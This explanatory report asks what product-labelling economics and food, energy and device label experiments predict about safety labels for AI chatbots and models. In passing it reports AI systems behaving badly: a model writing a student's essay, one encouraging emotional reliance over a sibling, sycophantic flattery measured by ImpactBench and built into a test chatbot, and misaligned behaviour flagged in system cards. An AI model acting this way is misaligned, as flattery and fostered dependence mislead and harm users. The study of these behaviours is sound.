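# What product labelling research predicts about safety labels for AI models

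## Kinds of label, and what AI models carry today

A safety label for an AI model is a short, standard statement about how the model behaves and what harm it might do, placed where people choose or use the model. Governments, university researchers and AI companies have all proposed such labels. The idea comes from labels for food, refrigerators, cars and restaurants, which economists and psychologists have studied for decades. AI labels are too new to have much of a record, so this older research is the best guide to what they would do.

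Suppose a parent who wants a homework helper for a teenager has narrowed the choice to Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both write fluently, and the parent probably won't learn which is better by trying them for ten minutes. Longer tests reveal things the parent would want to know. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes two simulated conversations. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 began by asking a stressed student for ideas and a few turns later handed over a finished essay. In the other, a user asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than their sister did, and it ended up describing itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". One conversation with each product can't show which is better, but a label could summarize thousands. It could also state simpler facts, such as the minimum age and what the company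 does with a child's messages.

### Four kinds of label

The nutrition table on a cereal box is an information label, which lists facts and leaves the judgement to the reader. A cigarette packet carries a warning label, which is required when a product contains something harmful, or more of it than a set limit. The energy label on a European refrigerator is a graded label that rates the appliance from A to G. The organic mark on a milk carton is a seal, which the milk gets only if it meets the requirement.

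An information label takes the most work to interpret. With a grade or a seal, someone else has done that work, and the reader has to trust whoever set the scale or pass mark. A seal also doesn't show whether a product barely passed or passed easily.

Chatbots make both approaches harder. In *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels*, an early proposal from UL Research Institutes, Judd and McGregor warn that a single seal could lead people to trust it blindly. Nutrition-style labels are difficult, they argue, because a small change in what a user types can change the output a great deal, and the same output can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Diet advice, for example, is much riskier for someone with an eating disorder. They therefore propose labels that vary with the user's circumstances. Such labels may well reflect the risk better, but they would be less standardised and so harder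 to compare.

### Three choices behind any scheme

The designer of a labelling scheme must decide whether it is compulsory or voluntary, whether firms declare their own results or an outside body checks them, and who the label is for. Under a voluntary scheme, a firm with a poor product can leave the label off, so much depends on what buyers infer from a missing label. A consumer may look at a label for a few seconds, while a company buying AI for ten thousand employees can pay someone to read a long report.

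Several AI schemes already exist, and they fall in quite different places on this grid. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidelines for a "chatbot info card". MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents an "AI Nutrition Label" for ten models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat models in words. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "Very Good" and GPT-4o as "Good", though both models are now several generations old. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives letter grades to companies instead of models. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute graded eight companies and gave few grades above a C. Developers also publish system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

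| Scheme | Kind | Compulsory or voluntary | Who does the assessing | Main reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDA's chatbot info card | Information label | Voluntary | The firm offering the chatbot | Consumers |
| MIT Media Lab's AI Nutrition Label | Graded label | Neither: outsiders publish it | University researchers | Consumers |
| MLCommons' grades | Graded label | Neither: outsiders publish them | MLCommons | Mostly business and technical buyers |
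| Future of Life Institute's index | Graded label, on companies | Neither: outsiders publish it | The institute | The general public |
| System cards | Too long to be a label | Partly compulsory, as some laws now require safety documents | Mostly the developer | Specialists |

None of the five is a warning label or a seal. The "Nutrition Label" has grades, which a real nutrition table does not. The three schemes that outsiders publish do not fit the first choice, because the developer neither volunteers nor has to comply. Because these schemes are independent, no developer has to display the result, so the parent must know that the grades exist and go looking for them.

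### Singapore's information card

In May 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, told Reuters that the government was discussing "nutrition labels" for AI products with technology companies. In the interview, which the Malay Mail carried, Teo said Singapore might start with a voluntary framework and would "see how effective these kinds of labels are" before deciding on the next step. The guidelines came out on 20 July. At the launch, according to The Straits Times, Teo compared the card to a medicine label, which leaves out most of the science and gives the drug's purpose, how to take it, its side effects and when not to use it.

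The card describes a chatbot rather than the underlying model, on the reasoning that most consumers encounter AI through applications. The firm that makes the chatbot available, which IMDA calls the deployer, fills in the card. The deployer is OpenAI for ChatGPT and Singapore Airlines for its customer-service bot, Kris. IMDA based the card's four fields on interviews with local users.

Under *what the chatbot can be used for*, the deployer lists the chatbot's tasks, limitations and any prohibitions, such as an age limit. IMDA suggests also naming the underlying model here.

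The field on *how reliable and safe the chatbot is* comes closest to a safety label. IMDA offers five headings for it: harmful content, risks to younger users, high-risk advice on subjects such as health or law, emotional reliance, and reliability in professional work. Under each, the deployer can name the risk, describe the safeguards, explain how it knows they work, and tell users what precautions to take. A description of testing or an assurance statement is enough evidence that the safeguards work, and deployers need not publish any scores.

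The field *how user data will be used and protected* covers what data the firm collects, who has access to it, whether conversations are used for training, and whether users can delete them or opt out. The last field, *how users can report issues*, gives a contact channel, the kinds of problem users can report, and what happens after a report.

All of this is voluntary, and most of it consists of suggestions. At a minimum, IMDA "strongly encourages" one substantive disclosure in each field, a short safety statement with a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot, and an easy way back to the card afterwards. A statement that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should verify answers before important decisions counts as substantive, but "We take safety seriously" does not.

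One of IMDA's aims is to let users compare applications, but the freedom it leaves to deployers makes this harder. If both applications the parent is considering had a card, one firm could fill the safety field with a caution about factual errors and the other with an account of its filter for violent content. Both would meet the minimum, but the cards would not help the parent choose. A deployer that builds on another company's model also need not vouch for that company's internal safety testing. IMDA lists a switch to a different model as a reason to revise the card if behaviour changes significantly, but a newer version of the same model may not require a revision, and the deployer decides what counts as significant.

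The number of firms that will take part is also a little unclear. The Straits Times wrote that Google, Meta, two banks, Singapore Airlines and the health-technology agency Synapxe would roll out their own cards within 12 months. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* relays a weaker statement from IMDA, that these organisations intend to use the guidelines "as a reference" over six to 12 months. IMDA plans to monitor how deployers implement the cards, which would show whether firms publish them. Teo's test was whether the cards are effective, and testing that would require measuring whether users choose or behave differently.

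### ImpactBench's "AI Nutrition Label"

ImpactBench, by contrast, scores everything it covers and does not involve the developers. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, the Psychology of Technology Institute, the University of Southern California and UC Berkeley led the project and launched it in October 2026. It measures how a model affects its users: whether it flatters them, encourages dependence, or does students' thinking for them.

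Each of the 809 metrics is one observable behaviour, marked as good (460) or bad (349). For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model then plays the user in a conversation of several turns with the model under test, pressing it at set moments. This gives six conversations per metric for each of ten models, or 48,540 in all. A judge, also a language model, reads each transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The tested model passes if a good behaviour is present or a bad one is absent.

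MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* condenses the pass rates to one page per model, with a grade for each category. The categories include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity, factual accuracy, agency and support for learning. The label deliberately omits an overall winner. Readers can compare two models side by side and, unlike with a nutrition table, trace any grade to the transcripts behind it.

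*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports that models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The best and worst models differed by 15.9 percentage points on being helpful and 38.6 points on avoiding harm. This matters for labels because a parent who judges models by helpfulness is using the dimension on which they differ less. The weakest area was learning and skill development, where models avoided the harmful behaviour in 16.3% of tests. Some results were worse for teenagers, and on one criterion models were 20 points less likely to give a teenager emotional support without language that builds dependency.

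The simulated users push towards failure on purpose, so percentages such as 53.1% measure performance under stress rather than in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab adds that passing a test of, say, support for users' agency does not show that anyone becomes more autonomous. The automated judge was reasonably reliable. On a sample of 18 metrics, the majority of an outside expert panel agreed with it in 83.3% of cases (Cohen's κ of 0.667, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The experts agreed less with one another. Their agreement on a similar scale, Krippendorff's α, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric. These low values suggest that specialists do not share a clear idea of what counts as a pass for some of these behaviours. Rankings also moved when the researchers changed the weights, and a letter grade on a single page conveys very little about any of these limitations.

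MIT Media Lab describes the project as independent because researchers, not the developers, evaluate the models. The project tests Google's Gemini and receives support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Nothing suggests that this support affected a score.

### What a system card contains

Developers publish most of their safety information in system cards, which some call model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a typical recent one and runs to 212 pages. (Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser ones.) The card has a four-page summary and an introduction, then covers seven areas of testing. Alignment (roughly, whether the model acts against its developer's or users' intentions) takes up 49 pages, capabilities 40, catastrophic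 risks such as help with biological weapons 31, and the model's own possible welfare 27. The other three areas are everyday safeguards, cyber capabilities and the model's safety when it acts as an agent. The parent would want the tests on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, which start on page 64 and fill about six pages.

Much of the content is candid. Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did, and that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, which adds its own safety instructions. So a model and a chatbot built from it could carry different labels that are both accurate.

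Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside evaluators contributed some. Even the outside contributions are not quite independent checks. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, the evaluation group METR (2026) worked unpaid and drafted its own summary for the card, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

System cards also go out of date quickly. The one for Fable 5 appeared on 9 June 2026 and ran to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic corrected it two days later, and the changelog in that model's *System Card* (2026) includes fixes to figures that had carried the wrong model's name. The 5.1 card followed in September, and on 9 November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release, with another card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews these documents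 regularly, found no meaningful change in the new card's section on training and concentrated on what was new. That is a sensible way to read the third card in five months, but the reader has to know the first two.

Some developers also publish shorter documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is one, though it too is written for people who know the field. It reports, for example, that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as another model, Sol, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A system card is better thought of as material for making a label.

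### What the evidence has to settle

Labels on AI-generated pictures and text, such as a "made with AI" tag on a photograph, are a separate subject. They describe where the content came from, not whether the model that made it is safe to use.

Research on older products bears on three questions about labels for the models and chatbots themselves. The first is whether buyers act on a label, or notice it and approve of it but buy what they would have bought anyway. The second is whether producers improve the product because of the label, which could happen even if few buyers read it, since a firm may dislike a bad grade for other reasons. The third is whether the label stays accurate once firms have learned how the scoring works and the people who check them have been doing the job for a while.

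## Economic theory: when labels should work and when they should fail

The best-known economic model of disclosure predicts that governments need not make labels compulsory, because almost every seller will disclose voluntarily. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the reasoning with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. If the box is marked "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven could have charged more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unmarked box is empty.

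Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process that leads sellers to disclose quality voluntarily. In a market with many sellers, the maker of the best product discloses first, to avoid selling at an average price. This lowers the average quality of the products whose makers stay silent, which gives the second-best maker a reason to disclose, and so on until only the maker of the worst product is silent. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. Because the buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad, the salesman does best to reveal everything. Grossman showed that even a monopolist would disclose, so the result doesn't depend on competition, but it does depend on buyers being suspicious of silence.

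### When silence pays

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay, in dollars, the quality they expect. If disclosure is free, every product above 0 gets a label. Now let disclosure cost 10. A labelled product of quality q earns q − 10. Call the cutoff Q, so that products below Q stay silent. Their average quality is Q/2, and suspicious buyers pay exactly that. A product right at the cutoff must earn the same either way:

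Q − 10 = Q/2, so Q = 20.

A product of quality 15 earns 10 without a label and would earn only 5 with one. Buyers of unlabelled products aren't fooled, since they pay 10 for products worth 10 on average. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this literature, cites a proof that compulsory disclosure is wasteful when cost is the only reason sellers don't disclose. In the example, a law forcing sellers to label the bottom fifth of products would cost 10 per product and only shift money from the worst sellers to slightly better ones.

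The case for a law is much stronger if some buyers are naive. Let half of them take an unlabelled product to be average, at 50, while the other half stay suspicious. If the seller can charge each buyer what that buyer is willing to pay, a silent product earns the midpoint of 50 and Q/2:

Q − 10 = 25 + Q/4, so ¾Q = 35 and Q ≈ 46.7.

Nearly half of all products now go unlabelled. The naive buyers pay 50 for these products, which are worth about 23 on average. More generally, if a share n of buyers is naive and disclosure costs k, the cutoff is (100n + 2k)/(1 + n).

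| Share of buyers who take silence to mean 50 | Cutoff if disclosure is free | Cutoff if disclosure costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20 |
| A quarter | 20 | 36 |
| Half | 33 | 47 |
| All | 50 | 60 |

Cost and naivety can each produce the cutoff of 20, so a count of missing labels can't show which is the cause or whether a law would help. To learn that, researchers would have to find out what buyers believe about a product without a label, as they have done in laboratory versions of this game.

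### Other ways unravelling can fail

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong. One is that sellers know their own quality. Milgrom adds that, in his model, buyers can effectively verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". If buyers can't verify this, a developer with a bad test result can pretend it never ran the test, and buyers can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst quality. Compulsory disclosure may even discourage testing. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects might run fewer studies.

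Another assumption is that quality has one dimension. Milgrom also considered a product with many attributes and a buyer who can process only a few of them. The seller then reports the most favourable few, and the buyer can infer only that the others are no better than the worst one shown. If a chatbot has ten safety results and its card has room for three, readers will see the best three. Singapore's info card allows this kind of selection because each deployer decides what to put in the safety field.

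*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) also points out that a missing certificate is bad news only if sellers are the ones who request certification. ImpactBench's researchers chose which ten models to grade, so a buyer can't infer much from a model's absence.

Finally, competing firms may prefer not to disclose even when disclosure is free. In a market with only two firms, labels can intensify price competition enough to leave both worse off. Some facts also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes, where all manufacturers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm, although some brands were less harmful than others.

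### A pass mark that firms can reach in two ways

The unravelling argument assumes that a product's quality is fixed and measured accurately. Once a label affects sales, firms have reason to change both the quality and the measurement. The effect is easiest to see with a seal, a form that voluntary labels often take. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose the test. American appliance labels fit this pattern. The voluntary Energy Star, as *Coarse Grades* observes, shows only that a product met an efficiency standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost.

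The reasoning about gaming comes from a theory of pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may work harder on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They can also raise scores without teaching anything. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students answers to a statewide test.

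A firm seeking a seal can raise its score by improving the product or by padding, which means raising the score without raising quality, for example by tuning the product to the test. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the seal is worth 10 to the firm. Gaining r points by improving the product costs r²/10, and gaining p points by padding costs p²/40. Each further point therefore costs more than the one before, and padding costs a quarter as much as improvement for the same number of points.

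A product that starts d points short needs r + p = d. In the cheapest mix, the last point of each kind costs the same. The cost of one more point is r/5 for improvement and p/20 for padding, so p = 4r. The firm therefore improves by d/5 and pads by 4d/5, at a total cost of

(d/5)²/10 + (4d/5)²/40 = d²/250 + 4d²/250 = d²/50.

The firm will pay this as long as d²/50 is no more than 10, so d can be at most √500, or about 22.4. Every product that starts with a quality of 47.6 or above therefore gets the seal. The weakest of them gains 4.5 points of real quality and 17.9 points of padding, which brings its true quality to about 52. It carries the same seal as a product of quality 95.

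No firm improves its product beyond 70, because the extra point costs money and a product at 71 gets the same seal, worth the same 10. Firms that started above 70 don't change their products, and neither do firms that started below 47.6, for which the seal is too expensive. If quality was evenly spread to begin with, about 22% of products end up at exactly 70, and none score between 47.6 and 70. Economists call this bunching and have looked for it among Energy Star appliances.

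Bunching doesn't prove that firms are gaming the test, though. If padding were impossible, firms would pay r²/10 for every gain. Products that started at 60 or above would pass, and those from 60 to 70 would again bunch at 70, but all of their gain would be real. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure the products independently of the test.

The total real improvement is also the same in both cases. Without padding, 10 products in every 100 improve by an average of 5 points, for a total of 50. With padding, about 22.4 products improve by an average of 2.24 points, which again totals 50. In this example, padding makes the seal misleading and spreads the improvement over more products, but doesn't reduce the total. The exact equality depends on the even spread of quality, the squared costs and a seal that is always worth 10. If buyers discover what the seal is really worth and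 pay less for it, firms will improve less too. Still, real improvement and gaming can occur together, so a study that finds one has not ruled out the other.

A finer scale would end the bunching but not the padding. If buyers paid 0.5 for every measured point instead of 10 for a seal, each firm, including the best, would raise its measured score by 2.5 points through real improvement and 10 through padding. Padding makes up four-fifths of the measured gain under either scheme, because its share depends only on how much it costs compared with improvement. If the testers made padding as expensive as improvement, half the gain would be real.

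The example leaves out what worried Holmstrom and Milgrom most, which is the work that nobody measures. If the measured task can be measured without error, their formula for the best reward per unit of effort on it is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort displaced by each extra unit of measured effort. If the benefits are 10 and 8 and each unit displaces half a unit, the right reward is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. If the unmeasured work is essential and draws on the same limited attention, the best reward can be zero, even with a perfect measure. But if the two tasks help each other, the ratio is negative and the reward in this example should be above 10. So a label that covered violent content but ignored emotional reliance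 could do harm if one team had to choose between the two problems, but could help if the fixes overlapped.

### The certifier's incentive

The certifier also has to run the test honestly. Suppose it finds that a client's product falls short. If it fails the product, the client leaves and the certifier loses future fees worth 10. If it passes the product, there is a 5% chance that the false pass is discovered, which would cost the certifier 100 in penalties and lost business. The expected loss from passing the product is 0.05 × 100 = 5, less than the 10 in lost fees, so the certifier is better off passing it. Once the chance of discovery exceeds 10%, the certifier is better off failing it.

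Retesting a small share of products could close that gap. If scandals alone expose 5% of false passes, and an independent laboratory retests a random share b of all passed products, the chance of discovering a false pass is 0.05 + 0.95b. This reaches 10% when b is about 5.3%, or one product in nineteen. This assumes that the retest catches every false pass, that the certifier can't guess which products will be retested, and that someone will impose the loss of 100.

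The same arithmetic could explain certifier drift. If a strict certifier faces a 15% chance of discovery and one client grows until its fees are worth 20, leniency towards that client becomes profitable, though the label looks the same as before. Dranove and Jin describe another route, in which a certifier builds a reputation by reporting accurately and later exploits it. Reputation can also reward leniency. A car exhaust inspector known for easy passes may attract more drivers, which is why many local motor vehicle departments test inspectors anonymously.

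In the example, leniency is profitable only because the client pays the certifier and can leave. If a public body assigned certifiers to firms and paid them from a common fund, failing a product would cost the certifier nothing, and even a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to deter leniency. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested changes of this kind. Charging readers instead of firms is hard because, as Dranove and Jin note, people who never buy the restaurant guide can still see the queue outside a well-reviewed restaurant.

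### How much a monopoly certifier reveals

Even an honest certifier may not want to reveal much. According to *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999), a monopoly certifier can do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

In the earlier example of products spread evenly from 0 to 100, suppose sellers can prove nothing without a certifier. The certifier charges just under 50 for a certificate that shows only that the seller bought one. If every seller buys it, certified products are average and sell for 50. A seller who refuses gets nothing, because buyers assume the worst. So every seller pays, the certifier keeps almost the whole price, and buyers learn nothing. This again depends on buyers assuming the worst. If half of them took an uncertified product to be average,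 a seller who refused would get 25, and the certifier could charge no more than 25.

One advantage of vague certificates is that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier who reveals nothing, as *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out. But such a certifier also gives them no reason to improve their products.

Lizzeri's model assumes that sellers know the quality of their products. AI developers know this only in part, which is why they test. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) extend the theory to such sellers. Their certifier can run tests that produce new information, and can also reveal what a seller already believes without testing. To reveal a seller's beliefs, the certifier offers the same certificate, which contains no information, at a range of publicly visible prices. Sellers who are more confident in their product choose a higher price, so buyers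 can infer a seller's confidence from the price paid.

Tests are less attractive to the certifier. If it offered less confident sellers an informative test, confident sellers would want that test even more because they are more likely to pass. The certifier would then have to leave confident sellers some profit to stop them from choosing the cheaper contract meant for less confident sellers. The monopolist therefore reveals everything that sellers already know but limits testing. In Celik and Strausz's main worked example, where quality is either high or low and all levels of seller confidence are equally common, the certifier runs no informative tests. They conclude that regulators should concentrate on encouraging new testing. The model assumes that buyers always see which certificate a seller chose and what it showed, so its conclusions would change if developers could hide bad test results.

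### Whether competing labels help

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Other models are less encouraging because sellers can shop around, which can inflate published ratings even when certifiers are honest. Suppose two honest certifiers each make an error of +5 or −5 points with equal probability. The average error is zero if a seller gets one rating and publishes it, but +2.5 points if the seller gets both and publishes the higher one, because at least one of the two errors is positive three times out of four.

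Label sponsors may also have different goals. *Competing Environmental Labels*, by Fischer and Lyon, compares a label run by an environmental group, which wants the greatest total improvement, with one run by an industry association, which wants the greatest profit for its members. Improvement costs some firms more than others, and each firm chooses which standard to meet, if any. If only one of the two labels is available, then under fairly general conditions the standard is stricter when the environmental group sets it.

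In their simplest numerical example, costs are evenly spread and buyers pay more for greener products, but each further step adds less to what they pay. The last column below shows the total improvement, which is each standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

| Labels available | Environmental group's standard (share of firms) | Industry's standard (share of firms) | Total improvement |
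| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental group's only | 9.0 (15.6%) | None | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | None | 2.16 (43.2%) | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.0 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 1.40 |

Adding the industry label to the stricter one raises the share of firms with a label from about 16% to 51%, but the environment gains nothing. Many firms that had done nothing now meet the weaker standard, but almost half of those that had met the strict one switch to the weaker label. The industry association also loosens its own standard when it competes with another label. When costs are distributed differently across firms, Fischer and Lyon find that the environment can be worse off with two labels than with the strict one alone. These results occur even though both labels are accurate and buyers know exactly what each one requires.

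Competition between labels run by campaigning groups may work differently. In the model of *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, a fixed number of groups compete by raising their standards, but standards fall when new groups introduce their own labels. If buyers can't tell a strict label from a weak one, another label may confuse them and make the existing ones less valuable.

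## Controlled experiments: do people choose differently when they see a label?

The economic models assume that buyers notice a label, understand it and act on it. Experimenters can test this directly by showing a label to some people, usually chosen at random, and comparing their choices with those of people who didn't see it. Researchers have run well over a hundred such trials on food labels, but only a handful on labels for AI systems.

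### Food labels and what people eat

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries, published between 1990 and 2014. Each study introduced a label on a menu, package or shop display. The studies measured what people ate or bought, and a few measured what manufacturers put in the food.

| Outcome | Change with labels | 95% interval | Results pooled |
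| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy (calories) | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

*Front and center* (2018), Tufts University's account of the project based there, reports that labels had no significant effect on how much carbohydrate, protein, saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people consumed. Manufacturers cut sodium and trans fat but made no significant change to calories, saturated fat or fibre, though few studies looked at these. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, pointed out that sodium and trans fat are additives, which may be easier to alter than the fat or calories naturally present in food. If AI developers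 respond in the same way, they might be quicker to add a filter for one kind of content than to make a model flatter users less.

The pooled studies also showed no consistent difference between types of label, or between voluntary and compulsory ones. This is weak evidence that the type doesn't matter, because several outcomes rest on five results or fewer. A bigger problem with the headline figures is that many of the 60 studies did not assign labels at random. Restaurant studies also often covered only a single meal.

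A newer and stricter review finds a much smaller effect on what people choose. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, pooled 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Labels led people who would otherwise have picked a 600-calorie meal to pick one with 11 fewer calories on average, a cut of 1.8%. The effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.06. An effect size of 0.2 is usually called small. The reviewers rated the evidence as high-certainty, and the result was almost identical when they counted only studies in which people paid for the food.

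People shown calorie labels also ate 5.9% less, close to the 6.6% in the older review. The reviewers have little confidence in the 5.9% figure because it comes from eight studies, mostly short ones in laboratories. The 1.8% figure is a better guide to choices in ordinary restaurants and shops.

An average this small can hide larger changes by a few people. If one diner in twenty switched to a dish with 220 fewer calories and the other nineteen ignored the label, the average would still fall by 11 calories. Similarly, a chatbot label that most parents ignored might matter a good deal to parents with a particular worry.

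### Warnings, traffic lights and grades

Calorie counts are information labels, and other kinds of label may affect choices more. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared warning labels with traffic lights, which mark each nutrient red, amber or green, and with Nutri-Score, which gives the whole product a colour-coded grade from A to E. It used a network meta-analysis, a method that combines studies comparing two labels directly with studies comparing each label to a common baseline. The baseline was either no label or only the nutrition table on the back of the pack.

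Nutrient warnings cut the energy in people's purchases by 12.9%, compared with 6.5% for traffic light labels. Warnings also multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61, compared with 1.5 for traffic light labels. If 30% of people would have chosen the healthier product without a label, these odds imply that about 61% would choose it with a warning and 39% with a traffic light label.

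These numbers are not consistent with one another. When Song and colleagues compared the labels with each other, Nutri-Score was better than nutrient warnings at steering people towards healthier products, with odds 1.51 times as high. Combined with the result for warnings against no label, this would mean that Nutri-Score multiplies the odds by more than five compared with no label. Yet Song and colleagues name only traffic lights and warnings as raising healthier choices against that baseline. The two figures presumably come from different studies, with different products and participants. The reviewers list high inconsistency between comparisons as a limitation, along with the fact that 95% of the studies took place in laboratories.

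They suggest more broadly that warnings work mainly by putting people off the worst products, while colours and grades draw them towards better ones. This is plausible and would matter to anyone designing an AI label, but the exact ranking of the labels is still uncertain.

A label that people like and understand may still not change what they buy. In Brazil, Khandpur, Mais and Martins (2022), in *A comparative assessment of two different front-of-package nutrition label designs*, showed 1,384 adults pictures of snacks with either a black triangle for each nutrient in excess or a single box with a magnifying glass. People who saw the triangle rated it as more useful and easier to understand, and they picked the healthier of two products more often (79% against 68%). But they were slightly less inclined to stop buying a favourite food if it carried the label. On a scale from 1 (continue to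 buy) to 7 (stop buying), the triangle scored 2.57 and the magnifying glass 2.79. The difference is barely significant, so the magnifying glass may not be the better deterrent. Still, a designer who had tested only clarity and approval would have expected the triangle to be clearly better at deterring purchases.

### Security labels and missing labels

Internet-connected cameras and televisions resemble chatbots more closely than snacks do, because a buyer can't see how secure they are. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports a discrete choice experiment with such devices. Participants chose repeatedly between products that differed in price, functions and security label, and their choices show how much they would pay for each feature.

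People were more likely to choose a device with a security label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they were willing to pay as much for security as for premium functions. The purchases were hypothetical, so people could easily overstate what they would pay. If a label showing weak security attracts no more customers than having no label, a firm whose product has weak security has no reason to display its grade.

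Unravelling depends on how buyers interpret silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied this with a two-player laboratory game. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high.

If receivers were fully suspicious, they would treat silence as a 1, and every sender with a 2 or more would report it. In the experiment, senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed silent, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average. Withholding low numbers was therefore a sensible strategy and not just a failure to understand the game.

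Without repeated feedback about the true numbers, these receivers were too trusting, much like the naive buyers in the earlier worked example. A diner gets some feedback on a restaurant with no hygiene grade if the food makes them ill, but a parent may never find out how an unlabelled chatbot handled a difficult conversation with their child, so there is little reason to expect experience to correct the error.

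### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

The experiment closest to a test of AI safety labels concerns sycophancy, or flattery of the user. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 2,610 of them. All had been through a real dispute over something like excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict for eight turns.

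All four groups used the same flattering chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The groups differed only in the banner shown above the chat throughout. One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

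Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot. They also rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows each banner's effect size compared with no banner, with 95% intervals for the last two outcomes.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
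| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

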